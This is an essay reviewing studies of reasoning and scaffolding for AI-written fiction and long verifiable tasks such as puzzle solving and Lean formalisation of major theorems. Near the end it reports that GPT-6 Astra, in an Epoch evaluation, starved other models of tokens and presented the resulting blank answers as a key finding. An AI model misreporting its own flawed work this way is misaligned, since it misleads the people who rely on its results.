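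More reasoning could also fail to improve a story because the model can't identify what is wrong with it. *LitVISTA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of understanding on chapters of English fiction. Models were given a list of events from a chapter and had to label each one as advancing the plot, elaborating on it or suspending it, and identify which other event it depends on. The benchmark tests analysis rather than writing, but revising a plot takes much the same skill.

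Reasoning raised some models' scores for analyzing plots and lowered others'. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.1 rose from 0.08 to 0.36 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.42 to 0.52, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.37 to 0.20 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.40 to 0.26. GPT-5.1 improved only at linking events and got slightly worse at identifying their roles. The human annotators often disagreed about those roles too, with a consistency of only 0.49 before they settled their differences, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

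Both explanations are probably right about different parts of writing. In R2-Write, about 70% of the useful revisions on WritingBench improved general qualities such as clarity and depth, and 20% corrected facts or logic. In research reports, which have to agree with source material, that second share was 35%. The traces also seem to have helped more with research reports. They raised the quality score by 9% over fine-tuning on final texts alone, compared with 5% on WritingBench, though the two scales may not be comparable.

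In a mystery that depends on a postmark and a railway timetable, a reasoning trace lets the model check whether the train had left before anyone could post the letter. That check has a right answer, so developers could reward it much as they reward a step in mathematics. A model can also reason at length about whether a widow should laugh at a funeral, but there is no right answer to check against, and the extra reasoning may not improve the scene.

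## Whether external scaffolding improves long texts

A model can check a postmark against a railway timetable in its reasoning trace, but it may not do so. In a long novel, the timetable may appear in chapter 3 and matter again in chapter 30, where the model has to look back at it without a reminder. A scaffold is a program outside the model that controls what goes into each prompt and when to call the model again. It can add the timetable to the prompt for every chapter that involves a train.

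Writing scaffolds supply some or all of the following:

- an outline, which sets out what each chapter has to achieve
- a store of facts, such as where the letter is and who has read it
- a critic, usually a separate call in which a model looks for faults
- a rule for when to revise and when to move on

In Flower and Hayes's model, the outline belongs to planning, the critic to reviewing and the rule to the monitor. Many novelists also keep a store of facts, such as a notebook of characters' ages and eye colours. A scaffold's successes aren't evidence for a single pass, but they can support premise 2 by showing that an organised sequence of thoughts helps with the task.

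### From AutoGPT to teams of agents

In a 2023 account of scaffolds, Herd compared a language model to a person with an excellent automatic command of language but no executive function or episodic memory. In psychology, executive function covers the ways people direct their own thinking, such as holding on to a goal or noticing that they are going in circles, and episodic memory is memory of particular events.

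AutoGPT imitated episodic memory by saving the results of earlier steps as text, searching them for passages similar to the current problem and pasting these into the prompt. Its executive function was weaker, and it often got stuck in loops or sidetracked, which reminded Herd of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex. As a simple remedy, Herd suggested having the program prompt the model to judge whether the recent past seemed repetitive.

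Later systems for fiction divided the work among agents, meaning calls to a model with different instructions. Agents' Room, from 2024, draws on narrative theory and gives each part of the job to a specialised agent, according to *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette, 2025). *From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) describes two more. StoryWriter drafts a fixed outline of events, divides it into chapters and hands the events to a writing agent one at a time. StoryBox starts with characters who act independently in a simulation, and a central storyteller makes a plot out of what happens.

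### How Magnet writes a story

Ho and colleagues built a third system, Magnet, in which the characters also come first. A person enters a goal for the story and describes each character, including their personality, relationships and abilities. The program then writes in a loop, adding about a paragraph each time.

1. For each character, Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, receives the character's description, the current goal, the recent story and the stored facts that concern the character. It proposes what the character does next.
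2. A critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks the proposal. If the action is vague, implausible, repetitive, out of character or useless for the goal, the critic explains why and Gemma tries again, up to a set number of times. The critic then lists the facts that the action would change.
3. A narrator, Claude Opus 4.7, selects the proposals that suit the scene and writes the next paragraph from them.
4. The program updates the store of facts, using only the actions that the narrator selected. In one story, Lucia is hiding a letter. When she produces it, the entry for "holding back evidence" changes from true to false.
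5. If one of those actions achieved the goal, Opus 4.7 sets a new goal and writes a paragraph leading into it.

Two timers also trigger a new goal. One goes off when a goal is still unfinished after 15 rounds. The other goes off every 40 rounds and moves the story into a different area of life, for example from a conflict at work to one in the family. Ho and colleagues had noticed that characters began to repeat themselves after about 15 rounds and goals after about 40. The timers deal with the loops that Herd saw in AutoGPT without requiring a model to recognise the repetition.

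Unlike StoryWriter, Magnet has no outline of the whole story. It plans only as far as the current goal.

### Fewer complaints than a single model

Ho and colleagues compared Magnet with StoryBox, StoryWriter and Opus 4.7 on its own. Each system wrote five stories at two lengths, about 20 pages (10,000 to 15,000 words) and about 100 pages (50,000 to 60,000 words). Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as editors. They listed faults in the whole story, five random sections and five random sentences, and scored each level out of 100.

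| System | Complaints, 20 pages | Complaints, 100 pages | Score, 20 pages | Score, 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 alone | 208.0 | 200.7 | 76.8 | 71.0 |
| StoryBox | 104.9 | 105.4 | 76.0 | 78.7 |
| StoryWriter | 120.3 | 106.4 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Magnet | 84.0 | 86.4 | 82.6 | 79.6 |

Magnet drew nearly 60% fewer complaints than Opus alone at both lengths and scored 5.8 and 8.6 points higher. But the number of complaints is a poor guide to quality, since StoryBox drew half as many complaints as Opus alone at 20 pages and still scored slightly lower.

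Most of the improvement at 20 pages was in the random sections, where complaints fell from 155.1 to 48.2. That accounts for 107 of the 124 complaints that Magnet avoided. The editors judged sections by whether a goal led to a conflict and an outcome, whether the opening and ending worked, and whether the story needed the section. Magnet's loop is well suited to this test because it gives the characters a goal in every round and rejects actions that don't advance it.

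The editors scored Opus alone slightly higher than Magnet on the story as a whole, 87.1 to 86.2 at 20 pages and 81.5 to 80.0 at 100. The final score is the average of the three levels, so at 20 pages Magnet's sections and sentences must have averaged about 81, against about 72 for Opus alone. The editors preferred Magnet's sections and sentences overall but not its whole stories, which is surprising for a system designed to hold long stories together. With five stories per condition, differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

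The drop in complaints is too large and consistent to be luck, but its cause is less certain. StoryBox and StoryWriter ran on GPT-5.4 models, so Magnet's lead over them may be partly due to Opus. Magnet also used three models and far more computation than a single call, costing about $6 for a short story and $30 for a long one.

The editors were language models, with the biases already described. Ho and colleagues checked a sample of the editors' work without knowing which system had written each story, and agreed with 268 of 320 complaints and 80 of 96 scores. So most of the listed faults were real. But the check can't reveal faults that the editors missed, and Ho and colleagues had designed the system themselves. They did not ask outside readers which story they preferred.

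To find out which parts of Magnet matter, Ho and colleagues removed one at a time and generated the 20-page stories again.

| Version | Complaints | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full Magnet | 84.0 | 82.6 |
| Without the critic | 109.0 | 78.1 |
| Without new goals | 119.5 | 78.4 |
| Without updates to the store of facts | 116.9 | 76.4 |

Every part helped, and without updates to the facts, the score fell to that of Opus alone. But even the reduced versions, including that one, drew little more than half as many complaints as Opus alone, so much of the drop in complaints must come from something they all share. This may be that the narrator writes one paragraph at a time from actions it did not propose itself. Testing a version with only that feature would have shown how much the other parts add.

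### The same model with and without a scaffold

In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) made a cleaner comparison by using the same models with and without scaffolds. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna write a story of about 10,000 words for each of 100 prompts, both in a single call and with several scaffolds.

In the paper's own scaffold, NSTAgent, the model first writes an outline, which then stays fixed. After each chapter it updates three lists. One describes the current state of each character, another records past events that may matter later, and the third contains what the story still has to resolve, such as a planted clue or an unanswered question. The prompt for the next chapter includes the outline and the lists but none of the earlier chapters. The model can search or reread those chapters and correct factual slips in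 them. A simpler scaffold, RollSum, uses the same outline but replaces the lists with a summary that the model rewrites after every chapter.

A larger DeepSeek model then counted contradictions and rated the writing from 1 to 10. The number of contradictions in the table is

density = E / (W / 10,000),

where E is the number of contradictions the judge found and W is the number of words it examined.

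| Method | DeepSeek: contradictions | DeepSeek: quality | GPT-5.6 Luna: contradictions | GPT-5.6 Luna: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 9.29 | 8.71 | 7.96 | 9.23 |
| StoryWriter | 11.80 | 7.35 | 7.68 | 8.41 |
| RollSum | 9.17 | 8.95 | 6.65 | 9.23 |
| NSTAgent | 6.39 | 9.00 | 6.83 | 9.26 |

NSTAgent reduced contradictions by 31% with DeepSeek and by 14% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Writing quality barely changed, rising by 0.29 points with one model and 0.03 with the other. StoryWriter made the writing worse with both models. It had scored slightly above Opus in Ho and colleagues' test, but there the two ran on different models. Another scaffold, DOME, stores its facts in a network of entities and relations. In a smaller test on 20 of the prompts, it needed about 3,500 calls per story and still produced the most contradictions and the lowest quality, which suggests that dividing the work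 among more calls can do harm.

Both models reasoned before writing even in the single call, so the table shows how much a scaffold helps a model that already reasons first. The gain over writing without prior reasoning could be larger.

The scaffold's clearest advantage is length. When asked to write 10,000 words in a single call, DeepSeek came within 20% of that target on only 21% of its first attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 74%. With NSTAgent, both models wrote stories of about 100,000 words with little or no loss of quality. DeepSeek's score was 9.20, up from 9.00 for the 10,000-word stories, and GPT-5.6 Luna's was 9.24, down from 9.26.

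A judge model that reads a whole novel overlooks many contradictions, so their density seems to fall as the text gets longer, even if the writing is no better. Wan and Chen therefore had the judge check roughly the last 10,000 words against everything before them and report only the contradictions that surface there. At 100,000 words, NSTAgent had about 7.2 contradictions with either DeepSeek or GPT-5.6 Luna. RollSum had 11.8 with DeepSeek and 9.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

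These two scaffolds cost about the same, at $1.32 and $1.39 for a long novel with DeepSeek, so a bigger budget can't explain NSTAgent's lead. How a scaffold stores facts seems to matter. Each time the model rewrites a summary, it may drop a detail that seemed minor, such as a postmark, but is important in a later chapter.

Wan and Chen also tested NSTAgent without its lists, using DeepSeek at 20,000 words. The model searched and reread earlier chapters 53 times per story instead of 31, but contradictions still rose from 8.35 to 9.40. Taking away the ability to search, reread and correct raised them to 9.79. The lists and rereading each catch some errors that the other misses.

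### Notes compared with the full text

Current models can take a whole novel as input, so a scaffold could show the model everything it has written. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares this approach with NarraWorld, a memory system that keeps facts about the world separate from what each character believes. Suppose Leo leaves a key in a drawer and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is out. If the memory held only the current facts, the model might send Leo straight to the book. NarraWorld records both that the key is in the book and that Leo believes it is in the drawer, so he looks in the drawer first. The system also tracks unresolved developments and possible continuations, and it groups events into scenes and plotlines.

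GPT-5 wrote stories of 14 chapters and at least 40,000 words from five openings. With NarraWorld, it received the previous chapter and selected notes. In the other condition, it received the full text so far. The four assessors were native English speakers with a background in narrative analysis. Two of them read each story without knowing which system had produced it.

| Quality | Weight | NarraWorld | Full text in view |
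|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 3 | 86 | 83 |
| Plot | 4 | 84 | 82 |
| World and coherence | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Style and creativity | 6 | 82 | 72 |
| Adherence to the prompt | 1 | 94 | 96 |
| Overall | 16 | 84.50 | 80.06 |

The overall score is a weighted average:

overall = (3 × character + 4 × plot + 2 × world + 6 × style + 1 × prompt) / 16.

Style and creativity account for 3.75 of NarraWorld's 4.44-point lead. If all five qualities counted equally, the lead would shrink to 2.2 points. Readers also agreed least about style, where two readers of the same story differed by nine points on average. With only five stories per condition, the result is encouraging but tentative.

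It is odd that a memory system improved style but not coherence. A model that can see 40,000 words of its own prose may copy its earlier mannerisms, but this is a guess. Readers also looked for contradictions in a separate set of shorter stories, 12 from each system. They confirmed one type of error in the NarraWorld stories and one in the stories whose full text the model could see.

Both conditions used the same outline and the same objectives for each chapter, so readers were comparing two scaffolds. Scores from an AI judge give some idea of what memory contributes. Stories written with the outline and recent text but no other memory scored 69.6, compared with 85.0 when the model saw the full text and 90.2 when it used NarraWorld. Without grouping events into scenes and plotlines, NarraWorld scored 81.1, which is worse than showing the model the full text. Correct facts apparently help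 the model less when it isn't shown which ones belong together.

### What a single call could do with the same budget

Neither the Magnet study nor the NSTAgent study gives the single model as much computation as the scaffold. With DeepSeek, a 10,000-word story cost about $0.02 with a single call and $0.17 with NSTAgent. For the price of one scaffolded story, the model could have written eight stories with single calls. If the two methods were equally good, the best of those eight would beat the scaffolded story eight times out of nine. So some of the scaffolds' advantage may come from extra computation rather than from organisation.

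A fair test would give the same budget to three methods: a scaffold, many independent attempts, and one draft revised repeatedly. Outside readers would compare the results. The last two methods need someone or something to judge which attempt is best or whether a revision helped, and models have been poor at this.

Gooding and colleagues had three models from 2024 revise documents such as essays, business memos and creative pieces. In each of ten rounds, each model applied five of its own suggestions, and people then compared the new version with the original. GPT-4o made cautious changes, and its ratings rose steadily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out its own suggestions most accurately, but it added so much text that the documents drifted from their original purpose, and it received the lowest ratings of the three. Ratings tended to be lower after larger insertions and higher after larger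 deletions.

Professional editors often suggested removing, rewriting or replacing something, while the models mostly suggested additions. The models also could not reliably predict which of their own suggestions people would find useful. If a scaffold uses such a model as its critic, more rounds of criticism may make the text longer without making it better.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of repeated revision. To explore a wide range of edits, Gooding and colleagues always applied suggestions that were as different as possible from earlier ones, and no model could stop when a document was good enough. Newer models may also judge their edits better. Still, repeated revision can make prose worse, even when the model follows each suggestion exactly. A rule for when to stop, such as the one in *R2-Write*, is therefore as important as the critic.

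### A scaffold against a human serial

*CreAgentive* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared scaffolded fiction with a long human work. In its system, agents playing the characters take turns building the plot, each with access only to what its character could know. Another agent scores the candidate plots. A writing agent then turns the winning plot into prose, using notes on earlier events and on what has to happen later.

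Five enthusiastic readers of literature rated the results from 1 to 10 on seven qualities. A single prompt to DeepSeek-V3 scored 7.50 overall. Two older scaffolds that work from outlines, DOC and Dramatron, scored slightly lower, while the researchers' own version of Agents' Room scored 8.07 and CreAgentive scored 8.28. The human work, a web serial called *Worm*, scored 8.71. Its biggest advantage over CreAgentive was in immersion, 9.2 to 7.4. The two tied on creativity, and CreAgentive was slightly ahead on complexity.

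The best scaffold ranked between a plain prompt and a human author, but the comparison was very uneven. The plain prompt produced eight short chapters, while CreAgentive produced 2,770. Nobody is likely to have read all of those, so CreAgentive's score probably reflects a sample. The human-written text was a single serial, which can't represent human fiction in general, and readers may have recognised it.

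None of these studies has readers compare a scaffolded book with a professional author's novel without knowing which is which. They therefore leave premise 3, that the model's result is better than people's, untested for whole books.

### Who supplies the organisation

If a scaffold improves a text, some of the credit belongs to the people who designed the scaffold. In Magnet, a person writes the opening goal and the characters. Ho and colleagues decided what the critic should reject, watched stories stall and set the timers accordingly. Opus 4.7 never had to detect that a plot had stalled, because people had seen this happen in earlier stories and built in a remedy.

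*Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of human expertise built into a scaffold. It describes a Google DeepMind app for fiction writers, developed with the help of 42 experts, including playwrights, screenwriters and academics. The app's planning programs draw on textbooks such as Robert McKee's *Story*. Before a scene, the model has to state what each important character wants, what is at stake and what stands in the way. It also lists well-known stories to avoid. In the more advanced versions, it generates several candidates, lists their strengths and weaknesses, and keeps the best.

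Writers praised the structure of the app's output more than the prose. One found the app "really good at setting scenes" but not at dialogue, and others called its output "generic" or "corny". The app took the structure largely from the textbooks and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the sentences. In the excerpt study, people had also supplied much of the structure, but trained readers liked the fine-tuned model's sentences.

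A scaffold also reflects its designers' taste. Mirowski and colleagues built an automatic judge that favoured consistent stories, but some of the experts wanted to be surprised. Two of them asked for more non sequiturs or an "absurdity dial". The researchers concede that such a judge may filter out oddities that experienced writers use as a starting point. Other writers doubted that one set of storytelling rules could suit every culture.

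Human writers don't invent all their methods either. The college freshmen whom Hayes and Wallace taught for eight minutes then revised much better, but the students still did the revising themselves. A model inside a scaffold can also do a good deal of the organising itself. In NSTAgent, the model writes the outline and selects which events to record and when to look something up. With the same tools and instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash often searched earlier chapters, while GPT-5.6 Luna rarely did and relied on its lists.

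However, a student can drop a method when it doesn't suit the text, while a scaffold with fixed rules follows its method without checking whether it fits the story. For example, Magnet has to change direction at the fortieth round, even if Lucia is just about to open the letter.

People have also begun to use AI tools to build the scaffolds. Wan and Chen used them to write much of NSTAgent's code but report that they developed its concept without them. The NarraWorld researchers report that AI assistants helped refine their concepts and methods as well. One could test how much of the organisation a model can supply by giving it only a novel's premise and having it design its own scaffold, including the categories of facts to record and the rules for revising. If readers liked the result as much as a novel written with a human-designed scaffold, we could credit the model with the organisation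 as well as the sentences.

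## Scaffolding on tasks whose results can be checked

Proofs tolerate errors less well than novels do, because a single false step invalidates a proof. A verifier is a procedure that reliably determines whether a result is correct, such as a proof checker or a good set of software tests. For proofs, puzzles and programs, researchers can often use a verifier to find out whether extra steps helped.

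### How errors multiply

Suppose a task has s steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a model gets each step right with probability p. If nothing corrects its mistakes, the whole task succeeds with probability

P = p^s.

At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets it complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, so at 99.9% accuracy it completes 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, it could make only about one mistake per 1.4 million steps.

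The formula applies to work done without checks. Someone who notices at step 40 that step 12 was wrong can go back, and reasoning models do this too. If a verifier catches every wrong step at once, a mistake only adds another attempt. Each step then takes 1/p attempts on average, so the whole task takes s/p. At 99% accuracy, 100 steps need about 101 attempts. Even a model that got only one step in ten right would finish after about 1,000 attempts, although its chance of getting all 100 steps right the first time is one in 10^100.

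### The Towers of Hanoi

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows both the problem and a remedy. It has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), researchers at Apple asked reasoning models to solve this puzzle by writing out every move. According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), the models did well with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero. Some readers concluded that the models only appeared to reason. Critics replied that models with tools can avoid this failure by writing a program of a few lines to produce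 the moves.

Meyerson and colleagues accept that a program could solve the puzzle but wanted to know whether a language model could carry out a very long procedure itself. Their scaffold, MAKER, makes one move at a time.

1. The program gives a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model writes the next move and the position that results from it.
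3. The program discards any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format. Early tests had shown that such answers tend to come from a model that has become confused.
4. The program calls the model again until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning move and the new position go into the next call, which receives no record of any earlier moves.

If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a lead of k votes picks the correct answer with probability

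1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

For p = 99% and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in 970,000 steps. The chance of getting a hundred steps all right is then 99.99%, compared with 37% without voting. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong about once in 1,000 steps, so a lead of three votes was enough for the twenty-disk puzzle, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

This reliability is fairly cheap, because the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total cost of a task with s steps therefore grows in proportion to s ln s, and going from a million steps to a trillion would not quite double the number of votes per step. Having each call produce more moves is riskier, because every move in a batch has to be right for the batch's vote to count. By the paper's formula, at 99% accuracy per move, batches of 10 moves cost about 9% more than single moves,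 batches of 100 cost 2.7 times as much, and batches of 1,000 about 23,000 times as much. The formula leaves out some problems with long batches, such as the many ways they can go wrong.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one and different attempts go wrong in different places, because it doesn't check whether an answer is correct. Both conditions held here. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting, and on a task where the model makes the same mistake most of the time, voting would select that mistake.

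People also did some of the thinking by supplying the strategy, deciding that one move should be one step, and choosing what information each call should include. Meyerson and colleagues say it is an open question how to automatically find good ways to divide a task. The model could probably have supplied the strategy, because it is the one that models most often suggest when they aren't given one.

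### How much a single call can do

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) use information theory to make a more general argument for dividing tasks in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning*. They argue that a single call has a limited capacity and that questions with many hops exceed it. Their "single pass" is one uninterrupted generation that includes a reasoning trace, so it covers much more than one-pass writing.

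The argument combines two facts. An output can't remove more uncertainty about the answer than the output's own entropy, and if uncertainty remains, some errors are unavoidable. When all answers are about equally likely, this gives

Acc ≤ min{1, (C + 1) / β},

where Acc is the accuracy, C is the entropy of the output in bits and β is the information the task demands. If C is 200 bits, perfect accuracy is possible up to a demand of 201 bits. At 402 bits, the model can be right at most half the time. Wan and colleagues call this an "accuracy cliff", but the limit falls gradually. A demand 10% above the threshold still allows 91% accuracy.

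The difficulty lies in β. Wan and colleagues define it as the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and the documents are known. In a multi-hop question the documents normally settle the answer, so β is strictly zero and the bound allows perfect accuracy. Like Jahrens and Martinetz's definition of a thought, the bound ignores how much work it takes to find the answer. To get a demand that grows with the number of hops, Wan and colleagues assume one:

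β(h, L) = β_0 + α · L · γ^(h−1).

Here h is the number of hops, L is the length of the documents, and β_0, α and γ are constants. The formula doesn't follow from the theorem, though it may be a good description of how difficulty grows.

They also tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on invented questions of one to four hops, with the relevant facts hidden among similar but irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell much as the formula predicted, although a formula with several adjustable constants can fit many declining curves. Their scaffold, InfoQA, did better than single calls. For example, to find the birth date of the lead actor in a film directed by the author of *Dune*, InfoQA first has the model find the author. It then puts "Frank Herbert" into the question, discards the reasoning and goes on to the next hop.

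The experiment supports using shorter questions and cleaner prompts, at least for small models. It doesn't show that a single call must fail. InfoQA has no verifier, so if the first call names the wrong author, every later call works on the wrong question.

### What a team of agents can speed up

A scaffold can also run many calls at once. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that each hold part of the input and send one another messages. They proved that one agent can imitate any team with about the same total work, by playing each member in turn. A team therefore can't save much work. It can finish sooner, but only if its agents communicate more as the input grows.

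How much time it saves depends on the task. The table gives approximate results for w agents and an input of N items.

| Task | Example | Time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find one name in a directory | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking | Work out whether a lamp is on after N entries in a log of switch presses | N/w + log w | About w |
| k-hop reasoning | Find the boss of a friend of a neighbour | About k | About k |

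The lamp task is easy to divide among agents. With a million entries and 1,000 agents, each agent works through 1,000 entries and reports whether its part leaves the lamp changed. The agents then combine their reports in pairs over ten more rounds, so the job takes about 1,010 steps instead of a million. Extra agents don't help in the last example because no agent can look up the friend until one has identified the neighbour.

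These theorems assume idealised transformers that follow their instructions without error, so they leave out one benefit of a team, that one agent can catch another's mistake.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long and skipped many steps that specialists can fill in. Formalising such a proof means writing out every step in a language like Lean so that a computer can check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents did this in August 2026. They produced 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion tokens of output.

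People had supplied the mathematics decades earlier. The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument and built on Mathlib, a library of proofs that mathematicians maintain together. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics during the run, and that the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. They only encouraged the agents and occasionally set priorities. For example, Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, told the agents to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

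The agents chose definitions and divided the theorem into 29,511 smaller ones, which they proved. Before working on a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true as written, and this caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another had relied on a false claim about the coefficients of certain series. The second agent checked the objection, agreed and gave up its planned proof. On the fourth day, an agent saw that a lemma depended on a result that the project had estimated would take months. Its colleague had expected the lemma to take days.

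Lean accepted or rejected each proof. An accepted theorem stays proved, so the agents' errors didn't multiply as they do in the first formula. If only one attempt in ten had succeeded, proving 29,511 theorems would have taken about 295,000 attempts, which is expensive but possible. Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is useful or whether a definition captures what a mathematician means by it. This limitation matters little for Fermat's theorem, because its final statement involves only whole numbers and powers, and another program confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib.

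Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions up to 4.33.1 that made Lean accept a tiny bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Independent checkers guard against such bugs, and the full proof passed two of them.

A verifier alone was not enough. In several earlier attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project, stopped working together effectively and repeated one another's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The project succeeded after Peng's team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which. An agent could look up an unproved statement that was ready to work on, or search plain-language descriptions for a theorem already proved. The platform did part of the job that Flower and Hayes assign to the monitor.

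Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests why this helped. Agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to treat one another as long-lived colleagues. On Prove2Me, one agent posted a statement and another returned a proof, so they had little to negotiate.

### The longest proof

Two months later, Axiom Math announced a still larger project on the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and obtained about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

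People had a larger part in this project than in Anthropic's. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors and show the initial plan of 108 milestones that they gave the agents. They don't say how much of the plan an AI system wrote. A Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), credits Axiom's software with dividing the proof into these milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

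The checking also exposed errors in the published mathematics. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record needed real attention. The most serious concerned a step in a 1986 proof. According to 虎嗅网, the project found a counterexample to that step. Specialists in the field helped with the repair, which required a new theorem. The agents therefore couldn't just copy the division they had inherited, because one of its pieces was false.

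A smaller project on the same classification shows how dependence between statements limits the speed a team of agents can gain by working in parallel. Between January and August 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere used a system called FormaTheoria to formalise four of the theorems the classification needs. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the proofs formed a network of 30,298 statements, whose longest chain of dependence had 458 levels. If every statement took equally long, even an unlimited number of agents could finish only about 66 times as fast as one. In practice, working in parallel made the system 4.2 times as fast.

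### The same theorem with a newer model

Anthropic later repeated the Fermat project, and comparing the two attempts gives the best available evidence on how much training can replace a scaffold. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents running on an early version of that model. The agents had general tools, including a shared database where they could claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, but they had no Prove2Me and no researcher to steer them.

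| Attempt | Organisation | What the agents started with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attempts | Without Prove2Me | A published proof to follow | Failed |
| August 2026, model comparable to Fable 5.1 | Prove2Me, with occasional advice from a researcher | A published proof and the one-line goal | 11 days, about 6 billion tokens, 13 million lines |
| Rerun, early Fable 5.2 | General tools, one lead agent and 999 helpers | 60 statements, their definitions and 47 proved lemmas | 28.7 hours, about 2 billion tokens, under 2 million lines |

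The newer model apparently did for itself much of the organising that Prove2Me had done for the older one. The agents could keep notes in a database, but they had to decide what to record and when to look it up. Training can therefore teach a model to do work that once needed a special scaffold.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because the rerun had far more agents, which explains some of its speed, and a considerable head start. The 60 statements were the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, so the agents didn't have to work out the top level of the division themselves. The definitions and the 47 lemmas came from finished work, and the agents were given a one-sentence sketch of the route to take. The scaffold also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to continue.

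A fairer test would give the older model the same statements, lemmas and tools. If it still failed, the rerun's success would be due mostly to training, but if it succeeded, much of the rerun's success would be due to the head start. Lean checked every proof in both successful runs, so neither run shows that a better model could do without a verifier.

### Is dividing the task the hardest part?

Harth argued that language models generate ideas well but lack an assessor, and also claims that dividing a task is the hardest part. The million-step puzzle fits the second claim, since a small model and a voting rule could do the rest once people had reduced the task to single moves. The formalisation projects also started from proofs that mathematicians had spent decades breaking into theorems and lemmas.

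But the agents also divided much of the work themselves. A published proof doesn't come with 29,511 separate statements, and some of its steps need a different argument in Lean. On the fifth day of the Fermat project, one agent was stuck on a geometric description of certain objects. It rewrote them as algebra and used a theorem of Milnor's to put the pieces together, a subdivision nobody had given it.

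Even a well-divided task can have hard pieces. Wiles had a complete plan when he announced his proof in 1993, but one gap took him a year to close, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. He closed it with an approach he had discarded earlier. That solution came from a long struggle with a single piece of the old division, though one could call it finding a new division.

Mathematics has another advantage that Harth overlooks. Lean can check that a theorem follows from several smaller statements before anyone has proved them. If the smaller statements leave something out, the check fails. If one of them is false, no agent can prove it, and one may find a counterexample. The agents can therefore test and correct the way they split up a theorem, as they do with a proof. Harth's claim is more convincing for research plans, because no program can check whether three proposed experiments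 would together answer the question.

### Work that no program can check

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks from its own work and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch counts that as failure because a person would still have to find and fix the faults. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks that require judgement.

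In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Every step after the first mistake may have been correct. A sceptical colleague would have asked why so many answers were blank, but no test failed and no error message appeared.

The results were similar in the next round, in which none of six models met Epoch's standard on any task (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

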